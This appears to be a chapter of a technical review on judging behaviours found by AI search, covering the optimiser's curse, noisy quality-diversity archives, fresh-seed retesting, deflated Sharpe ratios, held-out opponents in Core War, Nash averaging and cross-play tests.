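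The case doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' 1.2%, but it can't replace that figure. A famous conjecture remains open because known techniques have failed, so a proof is likely to need something new. By contrast, an agent has little reason to look for new techniques in an engineering task where known ones already score well. A single celebrated result also can't establish a rate, because nobody has classified all the other attempts by the same standard.

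### Interestingness and style

Some systems use a language model's judgement during the search itself. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to choose what an agent should practise next. The model is told which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others a person would find interesting. The agent then concentrates on the tasks that meet this standard and are at the right level for it to make progress. In the yard, a distance between descriptors might count circling the pillar eleven times as new after circling it ten times, whereas a language model can recognise that the variation is trivial.

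In experiments with a simple survival game, agents that used the model's judgement learned more than agents that chose tasks by learning progress alone. But the designers had added many repetitive tasks, so the experiments mainly show that a language model can filter out obvious repetition. Interestingness is also a poor test of whether a finished discovery is new, since a rediscovered tactic can be fascinating and a new one dull.

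A judge might also reward an unusual description instead of an unusual idea. An analysis by Lu and colleagues (2026), cited by Bhushan and colleagues, found that automatic measures of creativity favour novel style over novel concepts and that small changes to the prompt alter their results. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

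Bhushan and colleagues reduced the influence of style by summarising human and agent solutions with the same prompt, and they found no preference for length. But a short description can still be grandiose, and a summary can preserve the grand name an agent gives to an ordinary method. A more direct test would change style and substance separately. Researchers could rename the pillar-circling program's tactic "dynamic orbital occlusion" without changing what the program does. They could then keep the original plain description as far as possible, but replace circling with a different tactic. A good judge's novelty score should stay the same after the first change and change after the second. Human annotators should take the same test, because a model that agrees with them may have the same bias towards impressive names.

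## How much of a discovered behaviour's score is luck?

Every score is partly luck. An evader may last 50 seconds because it evades well or because the pursuer happened to start at the far end of the yard. A search that keeps the highest of thousands of scores selects for good luck as well as good tactics, so the winner usually does worse when rerun on the same test.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for people choosing between investments or projects. In its simplest case, there are three alternatives, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whichever alternative is picked will on average be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. Li and colleagues keep the best of three runs, which has the same effect if the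 runs differ only by chance.

The expected disappointment shrinks when the alternatives' true values differ, because the best one is then chosen more often. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gave the larger figures after a reader's query exposed an error in the simulation.

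An AI search compares far more than three candidates. Suppose their true qualities $q$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The search observes a score $x$, which is $q$ plus random noise. If the noise in one run has variance $s^2$ and the search averages $n$ runs, the noise in the average has variance $s^2/n$. The observed scores are then more spread out than the true qualities, and the highest of $N$ scores is on average

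$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\text{win}}] = \mu + e_N\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2/n},$$

where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three draws and 3.24 for 1,000. For any candidate, the expected true quality given its score is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid x] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2/n}\,(x - \mu).$$

The fraction is the share of an above-average score that reflects quality. Putting the winner's score into the second equation gives

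$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{win}}] = \mu + e_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2/n}}.$$

If a search tests 1,000 candidates once each, and true quality and run-to-run noise both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the winner's expected score is $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} = 4.58$, but its expected true quality is half that, 2.29. In a yard where the average evader lasts 20 seconds and both standard deviations are 5 seconds, the winning evader would be expected to last about 43 seconds in the search but average about 31 in later rounds. In the first example, averaging ten runs per candidate would lower the winner's expected score to 3.40 and raise its expected true quality to 3.09.

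The winner is also often not the best candidate. The best of the 1,000 has an expected true quality of 3.24, which is 0.95 higher than that of the winner chosen on single runs. The winner's score also overstates its true quality by 2.29 on average. A bigger search finds better candidates, but their scores overstate their quality more. With a million candidates and one run each, the winner has an average score of 6.88 and an average true quality of 3.44.

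The second equation is also a remedy, because it turns a score into a more realistic estimate. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the whole set of candidates. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a paper on decision trees used a similar method a year later. The adjustment can change the ranking if some candidates have more runs than others. A score of 4.58 from one run shrinks to 2.29, while a score of 3.00 averaged over ten runs shrinks only to 2.73.

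This correction depends on the assumed distribution, which is a weakness when the aim is to find something exceptional. If nearly all candidates are mediocre variants and one uses a much better new tactic, a correction based on fitting a normal curve to the scores will attribute most of that candidate's lead to luck. Rerunning the candidate can show whether its lead is real without any assumption about the others.

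### Luck in the simulator's settings

The same problem arises when the random element is the simulator itself. Robotics researchers often train a policy in many versions of a simulator, with randomly drawn masses, friction and delays, because they don't know the true values. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what this does to the winning score. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected score of policy $\theta$ over all possible settings and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ its average over $n$ sampled ones. Then

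$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is the *simulation optimisation bias*. It can't be negative, because the policy that wins on a sample scores at least as well on that sample as the truly best policy, whose sample score equals its true score on average.

Suppose the yard is dry half the time and wet the other half. Circling the pillar lasts 60 seconds on dry ground and 20 on wet, while dodging late lasts 38 on either. Circling is better, with an average of 40. If the search samples one setting, half the time it finds dry ground and reports 60 seconds for circling, and half the time it finds wet ground and reports 38 for dodging. The reported score averages 49, which is 9 seconds above circling's true average. With two sampled settings, the reported score averages 44.5 and this bias falls to 4.5 seconds. Muratore and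 colleagues prove that the bias never grows, on average, as the sample gets larger.

This bias is the difference between the reported score and the best achievable one, whereas Smith and Winkler's disappointment is the difference between the reported score and the chosen option's true score. In the one-setting search, the chosen evader's true average is 39 seconds, because the search picks the worse tactic half the time. The user's disappointment is therefore 10 seconds, one second more than the bias.

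Nobody can calculate the bias directly without knowing $J$. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the *optimality gap*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one, and use it to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

1. It trains a candidate policy on a set of sampled simulators.
2. It trains several rival policies, each starting from the candidate but using its own fresh set of simulators.
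3. It compares the candidate with each rival on that rival's simulators, with the same random starting states and sensor noise for both.
4. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the average shortfall by repeatedly resampling the measured differences.
5. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, it stops. Otherwise it repeats the process with more simulators.

The comparison favours the rivals by design, because they trained on the same simulators used for the test. The estimated gap should therefore be too large rather than too small. In a toy problem about setting a catapult without knowing whether it is on Mars or Venus, training on 30 sampled worlds gave a true gap of about 4.23 metres and an estimate of 4.97. In harder problems, training may fail to find a good rival, which would make the candidate look better than it is. SPOTA partly guards against this by replacing any rival that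 loses to the candidate with a better one, if one is available.

The test requires a lot of simulation, most of which trains rival policies that nobody will use. With ten rivals, each using as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the samples train the candidate. On two real balancing machines, policies trained across varied simulators mostly worked, while those trained on a single setting failed in 38 of 40 trials on one machine and in all ten on the other. But a competing method that varied the simulator without SPOTA's stopping test also transferred in most cases, so these trials are better evidence for varying the settings than for the test. The guarantee also covers only settings drawn from the same distribution, and more sampling cannot correct an error that all the simulators share.

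### Lucky runs in a map of behaviours

A quality-diversity search keeps the best-scoring candidate in each cell of its map, so luck can distort thousands of results at once. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) studied this in MAP-Elites, which normally runs each candidate once. Luck can affect both a candidate's score and its behaviour descriptor.

A poor policy can take a cell and keep it because of one lucky score. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the example of a robot controller that walks in only 1% of trials. If a search tries 100 such controllers once each, there is a 63% chance that at least one walks and enters the map as a walker. MAP-Elites doesn't test it again, so only a controller with a higher score can replace it. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*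 (2022) describes a real case. The best one-legged hopper in a map had a recorded score of 2,648.31, but when the researchers watched it, it fell over after a few hops.

A noisy descriptor puts a policy in the wrong cell. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a faulty sensor reading makes a four-legged gait look three-legged. The four-legged walker enters the three-legged cell and replaces the real three-legged walkers because it is faster. The map then appears to contain a behaviour that the search has lost. Erratic policies benefit from this noise because they end up somewhere different on each run, which gives them chances to fill many cells.

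To measure the damage, researchers build a *corrected archive*. Flageat and Cully ran every stored policy another 512 times, took the median score and median descriptor, and entered the policies into an empty map under the usual rules. They chose 512 because the errors had levelled off by then, judging by comparisons with 16,384 runs. The total quality of the new map is the *corrected QD-score*, and the proportion lost is

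$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{QD-score} - \text{corrected QD-score}}{\text{QD-score}}.$$

Suppose somebody retests the seven evaders in the earlier map of the yard. They first lasted 50, 45, 40, 40, 35, 30 and 20 seconds, and now last 42, 38, 36, 33, 30, 27 and 22. The retest also places the second and fifth evaders in the zones of the first and third, which last longer, so the second and fifth drop out. The total for the remaining five is 160 seconds, 38% less than the original 260, and coverage falls from 70% to 50%.

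Real losses can be much larger. In *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (Flageat, Allard and colleagues, 2022), MAP-Elites searched for ways to move a simulated four-legged robot to different places. After 50 more runs of each policy, coverage and QD-score had both fallen by up to 80%. Random search found less, but a larger share of what it found held up, because it did not build on lucky results. Flageat and Cully even found that a version of MAP-Elites that tried only random policies achieved a higher corrected QD-score on a two-legged walker than the ordinary version.

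The correction can also hide differences between runs. If an evader lasts 60 seconds in 300 of the 512 runs and 2 seconds in the others, its median is 60 seconds but its average is 36. Summarising the descriptor can cause a similar problem. If an evader runs equally often to two opposite corners, its average finishing position is the middle of the yard, where it never finishes. Flageat and Cully acknowledge that descriptors with several clusters cause this problem. Reporting the spread of both scores and descriptors would reveal such cases.

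### When to retest during a search

Running every candidate several times before storing it reduces the effect of luck but leaves fewer runs for new candidates. With 1,024 runs per generation, a search can try 1,024 candidates once or 32 candidates 32 times. In Flageat and Cully's experiments, repeated testing of every candidate did surprisingly badly, and with the smallest budget it did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. They suggest that repeated testing rejects early, unreliable gaits that could have led to good ones. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) also warns that running every candidate 30 times would not fill the map, because the search would spend too much time on unpromising candidates.

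It seems better to let doubtful candidates in and test them again later. Flageat and Cully's Archive-sampling retests the whole map once per generation and keeps spare candidates in each cell in case the top one's score was luck. It did well on the hardest task, a four-legged robot, but retesting a large map can use up the entire evaluation budget.

Extract-ME, which Flageat, Huber and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets aside a fixed 25% of the runs for retesting. It removes some stored policies from the map, runs them again, combines the new results with the old and puts the policies back wherever they now belong. The highest-scoring policies in each cell are the most likely to be retested. Extract-ME matched the best existing method on every task and beat all existing methods on the four-legged robot.

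The same idea also improved another search method without any extra runs. The original version tried 128 new policies per generation, while the modified one tried 96 and retested 32 old ones. The modified version had a higher corrected QD-score on all three walking tasks, so using a quarter of the runs to retest old policies helped more than using them to try new ones.

Another approach is to make the policies more consistent. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) take a finished map and adjust each policy to score well and land in its intended cell more often. They report gains of at least 50% in quality and coverage. However, the method needs about ten times as many runs as its competitors. It also changes the policies, so finding out whether the original discovery was lucky would still require testing the original policy.

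### Testing the winner on fresh runs

When a search looks for a single best behaviour, the simplest safeguard is a two-phase protocol, which searches with cheap tests and then reruns a few finalists with fresh random seeds. (A *seed* is the number that determines a program's random choices.) For the normal model with both standard deviations equal to 1, the possibilities compare as follows:

| How the search uses its runs | Total runs | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
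|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, one run each | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 200 candidates, five runs each | 1,000 | 3.01 | 2.51 |
| 100 candidates, ten runs each | 1,000 | 2.63 | 2.39 |
| 900 candidates once, then ten fresh runs for each of the top ten | 1,000 | about 3.1 | about 2.9 |
| 1,000 candidates, ten runs each | 10,000 | 3.40 | 3.09 |

The two-phase search gets most of the benefit of the last row with a tenth of the compute. But its winner's score, the average of ten fresh runs, is still about 0.2 too high, because choosing the best of ten finalists again favours lucky scores. An unbiased score requires a third set of runs, for the chosen finalist alone.

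*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used four evolutionary algorithms to search for schedules of extra rewards that would help an agent learn to find its way through small grid worlds. During the search, every agent trained with the same seed, 42. In a second phase, ten agents trained with each winning schedule, using seeds 42 to 51. This phase revealed that, on one task, the winning schedules from two algorithms did much worse than no extra rewards. They scored zero with seven of the ten seeds and averaged 0.266, against 0.871 for agents without extra rewards. The two algorithms had arrived at equivalent schedules, so this is better seen as one failure than as two.

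Even this test was slightly biased in the schedules' favour. Seed 42 had already been used to select them, so only nine seeds were fresh. If seed 42 was one of the three successes, which seems likely, the average over the other nine was only about 0.20. The final evaluations also reused the search's evaluation seed, so the agents probably faced the same 50 layouts that were used to pick the winner. Rerunning a fixed seed gives the same score every time, which can be mistaken for reliability.

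When fresh runs are impossible, researchers can split their data, choose the winner with one part and estimate its quality with the other, then swap the parts and average the two estimates. This is called *cross-fitting*. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared it with other corrections for randomised experiments, partly in simulations based on data from an online testing platform. Cross-fitting did best when the options were similar, but the winner's plain average did best when they differed greatly. Experimenters seldom know in advance which case they are in, which is a good reason to do fresh runs when a simulator makes them easy.

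### Intervals over repeated runs

A score should come with an interval that shows how much it might change in another set of runs. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues made an influential case for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Researchers were comparing algorithms using only a few training runs each, so differences due to chance could be mistaken for progress. The paper recommended confidence intervals calculated by resampling the runs. It also recommended the *interquartile mean*, which averages only the middle half of the scores and so depends less on outliers.

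Some researchers check for luck more thoroughly than others. Flageat, Huber and colleagues repeated each search ten times, reported medians and quartiles, and adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reported averages and standard deviations over ten seeds but omitted significance tests, reasoning that ten seeds may be too few.

Agarwal and colleagues' advice is meant for comparing learning algorithms, so it needs adapting for a discovered behaviour. Repeating the whole search shows how reliably it finds good policies, but measuring how good one finished policy is requires rerunning that policy. The interquartile mean can also hide the failures that matter most. Two of ten pursuers caught the pillar-circling evader within eight seconds, but dropping the two highest and two lowest scores removes both of those catches and raises the average from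 47 seconds to 56.7.

Adding a confidence interval doesn't correct the bias in a score that comes from the runs used for selection. With 1,000 candidates and one run each, the usual 95% interval around the winner's score of 4.58 runs from 2.62 to 6.54, which excludes the winner's expected true quality of 2.29. Over many such searches, these intervals would contain the winner's true quality only about a third of the time. With ten runs per candidate, they would contain it about 85% of the time.

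### Correcting for the number of trials

The problem is harder in finance, where a program can generate and test thousands of trading strategies on historical prices, but nobody can rerun history with a fresh seed. The usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed comparing the best strategy's ratio with the highest ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce.

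If $N$ independent strategies are all worthless and $V$ is the variance of their measured Sharpe ratios, the highest ratio will be about

$$\text{SR}_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\Big)\right],$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$, $e \approx 2.718$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$. The expression in square brackets is an approximation to $e_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

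$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{\text{SR}} - \text{SR}_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3\widehat{\text{SR}} + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}\widehat{\text{SR}}^2}}\right).$$

Here $\widehat{\text{SR}}$ is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio per period, $T$ is the number of returns, and $\gamma_3$ and $\gamma_4$ are their skewness and kurtosis. The denominator adjusts for strategies that make small, steady gains and occasional huge losses, which can have a high Sharpe ratio until one of those losses occurs. The result is between 0 and 1, and researchers commonly require at least 0.95.

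In Bailey and López de Prado's example, a strategy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 daily returns, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. It is the best of 100 strategies whose yearly ratios have a variance of 0.5. Converted to daily figures, the winner's ratio is 0.158 and the benchmark is 0.113, which gives a deflated ratio of 0.90. Changing only the number of trials gives the following results:

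| Strategies tried | Yearly Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.999 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.64 |

A track record that would be excellent evidence for a strategy chosen in advance is therefore weak evidence for the best of 1,000. Anyone who reports only the winner leaves out the number of strategies tried, which readers need to judge the result.

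Trials are hard to count in an evolutionary search. Candidates descend from one another, so 1,000 slight variants of one strategy are less likely to produce a high score by luck than 1,000 unrelated strategies. Counting every variant as a separate trial therefore makes the correction too strict. The correction is too lenient if the count leaves out earlier searches that the researcher abandoned.

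If some candidates really are better than others, $V$ also includes differences in quality as well as noise, which makes the benchmark too high. In the example of 1,000 candidates with one run each, the observed scores have a variance of 2, and the benchmark is about 4.6. The average winner scores 4.58, so it would look no better than luck, even though its expected true quality is 2.29 standard deviations above the mean. With a simulator, experimenters can rerun a sample of candidates to measure the variance due to noise alone, and use that instead. Here that variance is 1, which lowers the benchmark to about 3.3, and the average winner clearly exceeds it.

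## Does the behaviour work against opponents and partners it has never met?

Fresh runs can show that a winner's score was not luck, but only against the opponents used in those runs. An evader that trains against a single pursuer may learn little beyond that pursuer's habits. Experimenters therefore keep some opponents out of the search and use them only in the final test. A policy's *generality* is the share of these *held-out* opponents that it defeats or ties.

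### Programs that fight in a shared memory

Core War, the programming game in which Kumar and colleagues ran their search, suits this kind of test because people have been writing programs for it since 1984. The programs share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the simulator executes one instruction from each program in turn. Any program can overwrite any cell, including a rival's code. A process (a running thread of a program) dies when it reaches an instruction called DAT, and a program with no processes left loses. Standard strategies include bombing, which scatters DATs through memory, and replication, which copies the program to many places so that some copies survive.

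In a battle of $N$ programs over $T$ steps, the survivors at each step share $N/T$ points. Suppose two programs fight for 80,000 steps and one dies halfway through. Each earns 0.5 points in the first half, and the survivor earns 1 point in the second, so it wins by 1.5 to 0.5. Kumar and colleagues average the result over 20 battles with random starting positions.

Their method, Digital Red Queen, starts with one program, $w_0$, and proceeds in rounds. In round $t$ it looks for

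$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\, \{w_0, \dots, w_{t-1}\})\big],$$

the program that scores best on average in battles with all the earlier champions at once. A small language model from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and rewrites the candidates. MAP-Elites sorts them into cells by how many processes they launch and how much memory they use. The winner joins the list of champions and never changes again.

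### Specialists and generalists

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 rewriting steps per opponent.

| What they tested | Share of the 294 human programs |
|---|---|
| One program written without any search, on average | 1.7% defeated |
| All the evolved programs together | 89.1% defeated, 96.3% defeated or tied |
| One evolved program, on average | 27.9% defeated or tied |

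The 96.3% is essentially a training score. It is the share of human programs that at least one evolved program defeated or tied, and every human program had a specialist evolved to beat it. A player could benefit from this collection only by knowing the opponent in advance and choosing the right specialist. For a player who must commit to one program, the relevant figure is the 27.9%.

The two figures also show that the specialists tend to succeed against the same opponents. If each could handle a random 27.9% of the human programs, we would expect ten of them together to handle $1 - 0.721^{10}$, or 96.2%. The 294 specialists together handled only 96.3%, and 11 human programs defeated them all.

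Kumar and colleagues then ran the full method from 96 different human programs and tested the champions against 317 human programs from public collections. Average generality rose over the rounds. One champion defeated 254 of the 317 and tied another 14, for a generality of 84.5%. It appears in the paper as an example of a strong program, so its score is probably a little too high. Each run trained against only one human program, so the result would barely change even if that program was among the 317.

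Generality also rose when each new program faced only the previous champion, so a changing opponent may be enough to favour more general tactics. Facing more past champions had a clearer effect on *cycles*, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Increasing the number of past champions from one to ten reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

This reduction in cycles is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The search's training goal is for each champion to beat all its predecessors. If it fully succeeded, there could be no cycles, because the newest of any three champions would beat the other two. Fewer cycles therefore mean that the search came closer to that goal. Only tests against the held-out programs can measure how the champions do against outsiders.

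### Similar behaviour, different code

The 96 runs can also be used to test novelty. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its 317 scores against the human programs, and its code by a text embedding. Over the rounds, the behaviour of champions from different runs became more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. The paper compares this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The trend is weak and appears only across many runs, and full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

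Nearly all the champions would count as new to the search if judged by their code, but fewer would if judged by their results. Someone who sees only one run can't discover this, because the similar champions are in the other 95 runs. Rerunning a search from different starting points is therefore a useful check on a claim of novelty. If many runs arrive at the same behaviour, it is probably a good way to play the game, but people may well have found it too. In Core War, the best programs tended to launch many processes, which is close to the replication that players already use. Another champion combined replication with bombing, so at most the combination was new.

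Neither measure identifies tactics directly. Two programs that beat every opponent decisively would have almost identical scores even if one bombed and the other replicated, so some of the convergence may just reflect improvement. An embedding of raw code can change when somebody renames a label or rewrites a comment, although it contains some information about performance, since a linear model predicted generality from it with an $R^2$ of 0.46. Comparing what the programs do during battles, such as where they write and when they copy themselves, would be a better test of whether they share a tactic.

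### Why a single rating can mislead

Generality gives every held-out opponent the same weight. Many researchers instead use *Elo ratings*, which come from chess and predict that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their ratings. Only the difference matters, so Elo assumes that all skill lies on one scale. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 4 to 1.

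Real programs break this rule. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) examined two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network, and an older Go program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo's predictions favoured the wrong program in two of the three pairings.

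To see how a cycle affects a ranking, suppose players in the yard take turns as evader and pursuer, and whoever evades for longer wins. Circler runs round the pillar, Doubler changes direction behind it, and Dodger waits until the last moment. Circler beats Dodger in 8 games out of 9, Dodger beats Doubler in 2 out of 3, and Doubler beats Circler in 2 out of 3. Circler has the highest average win rate, but only because it beats Dodger so often.

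Now two exact copies of Doubler join the tournament, and copies win half their games against each other.

| Policy | Average win rate, three policies | Average win rate, with two more Doublers |
|---|---|---|
| Circler | 61% | 47% |
| Doubler | 50% | 50% |
| Dodger | 39% | 53% |

Dodger moves from last to first, although no player has changed how it plays. Elo gives the same two rankings because it ranks players by average win rate when every pair plays equally often. Duplicates distort generality in the same way. If 50 of the 317 human Core War programs were variants of one bomber, a champion that beat that bomber would get credit for it 50 times.

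### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to remove the effect of duplicates. Imagine a game in which two people each choose a policy, or a mixture of policies, to play for them. The payoff is the logarithm of the odds that the first person's policy wins. If $A$ is the table of payoffs, the *Nash equilibrium* is the mixture $p^*$ that no other mixture can beat on average, and each policy's score is its average payoff against that mixture:

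$$n = A\,p^*.$$

If several mixtures qualify, the method takes the most evenly spread one.

With logarithms to base 2, Circler's odds of 8 to 1 against Dodger are worth 3 points, and the 2-to-1 odds in the other pairings are worth 1. The equilibrium is one fifth Circler, one fifth Dodger and three fifths Doubler. Against this mixture, Circler gains $3 \times \frac15$ from Dodger and loses $1 \times \frac35$ to Doubler, so its score is 0. Dodger and Doubler also score 0. *Nash averaging* replaces the ranking with a three-way tie, which seems right when each policy beats one rival and loses to the other. Adding two more copies of Doubler splits the original three fifths among the three copies and leaves every score at 0.

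The ranking changes more if Doubler also beats Dodger, even if only by 51% to 49%. Doubler then beats both rivals, so the equilibrium consists of Doubler alone.

| Policy | Average win rate | Nash score |
|---|---|---|
| Circler | 61% | −1.00 |
| Doubler | 59% | 0 |
| Dodger | 30% | −0.06 |

Circler ranks first by average win rate but last by Nash averaging, which now measures only how each policy does against Doubler. Nash averaging is the relevant test if you expect to face the strongest opponent, but Circler is still the best choice if you expect to meet all three equally often.

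The example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that a small change in one win rate can change the ranking sharply. If Dodger wins 51% of its games against Doubler, all three policies tie, but if it wins 49%, Circler comes last by a wide margin. An experimenter would need nearly 10,000 games to get a 95% interval around 51% that excludes 50%. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can change abruptly in this way. They also warn that the results depend on which agents are in the data, and that a user may have good reasons to prefer different weights.

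*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) adds objections to Nash averaging that matter most when agents perform tasks instead of playing each other. Nash averaging treats the tasks as an opponent that picks whichever are hardest for the agents, so it can ignore most of the evidence. For eight agents on 54 Atari games, it gave weight to only four games and ranked four agents equal first. When Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a random player, it again gave weight to four games, but only one of them was the same as before. The scores must also be comparable across tasks. Without rescaling, all the weight would have gone to a skiing game whose scores are large negative numbers.

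They recommend voting methods, which treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. On records of 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a negotiation game for seven players, some of these methods predicted the order of finish better than Elo did. The method they favour, maximal lotteries, is closely related to Nash averaging, which *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes as a more general rediscovery of it. According to the same paper, later extensions to games with many players are sometimes affected by duplicates. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) develops an equilibrium method for cases where the best agent depends on the context.

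The safest way to report a single discovered behaviour is to publish the full table of results against each opponent. Readers can then remove duplicate opponents, look for cycles and weight the opponents to suit their purpose.

### What a 20-game match proves

When a program is stronger than any available rival program, researchers often test it against a human champion. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned the board game Stratego through self-play. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

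Counting a draw as half a win gives a score of 85%. The standard deviation of the 20 results is 0.286, so a 95% interval for the long-run score is

$$0.85 \pm 2.09 \times \frac{0.286}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.85 \pm 0.13,$$

or about 72% to 98%. If draws are left out and the players are equally strong, the probability of winning at least 15 of 16 games is 17/65,536, or about 0.00026. This agrees with the limit that Sokota and colleagues report. Even 20 games are therefore enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

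Both calculations assume that the games were independent, but Sokota and colleagues stress that they were not. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win. That makes the result more impressive, because he could have used a weakness found in one game in the next. But the interval accounts only for luck in the games against Niemeijer. A thousand more games against him would narrow it without showing how Ataraxos would do against anyone else.

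Sokota and colleagues report several further tests:

- At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against people who attended, which gives an interval of about 83% to 99%.
- It won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older programs. Sokota and colleagues consider this only a sanity check, because the programs are so weak.
- In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, a version of the system won four 50-game series against three top players.

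The system's closest Barrage series, against Niemeijer, ended with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. The interval for that result runs from about 41% to 69%, which includes 50%, so the series alone does not show which player was stronger. The system played that series with its neural network alone. It won the next series against Niemeijer by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, using the search that normally refines its moves.

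An earlier Stratego program, DeepMind's DeepNash, shows how much the choice of opponents matters. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a website, or 84%, close to Ataraxos's score against Niemeijer. But most top players had already left the site, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. Sokota and colleagues asked for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

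Ataraxos could have ended up with tactics that worked only against copies of itself. Before each move, it simulates continuations in which its own network plays both sides, then adjusts the network's choice. A penalty normally keeps the adjustment small. When Sokota and colleagues removed the part of the penalty that ties the choice to the network, the system's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the network's 2,095 without search. The search had started to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

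A public ladder, where anyone can play, provides more varied opponents than a match. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports results from both for an agent that plays an online strategy game with hidden information. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The interval for its win rate is about 68% to 79% in the longer match and about 49% to 77% in the shorter one. An opponent trained specifically to find weaknesses is still needed, because it can play far more games than any person.

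### Partners from other training runs

Unfamiliar behaviour from an opponent may be a mistake that a good policy can exploit, but from a partner it can make a joint plan fail. Policies that train together often develop private conventions, which work well within the group but fail with a new partner who hasn't learned them.

Suppose two pursuers trap an evader by going round the pillar in opposite directions. In the first training run, the pursuer nearer the gate learns to go clockwise and its partner anticlockwise. In the second run they learn the reverse, and in the third they learn the same rule as in the first. In a *cross-play* test, researchers team up policies from different runs. The table gives the percentage of evaders each team catches.

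| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from run 1 | 90 | 30 | 85 |
| Policy from run 2 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Policy from run 3 | 85 | 30 | 90 |

The diagonal entries, which show the usual test with partners that trained together, average 90%. The other entries average only 48%. The policies from runs 1 and 2 are each competent, but they do not share a convention, so when they form a team, both go the same way round and the evader stays ahead of them.

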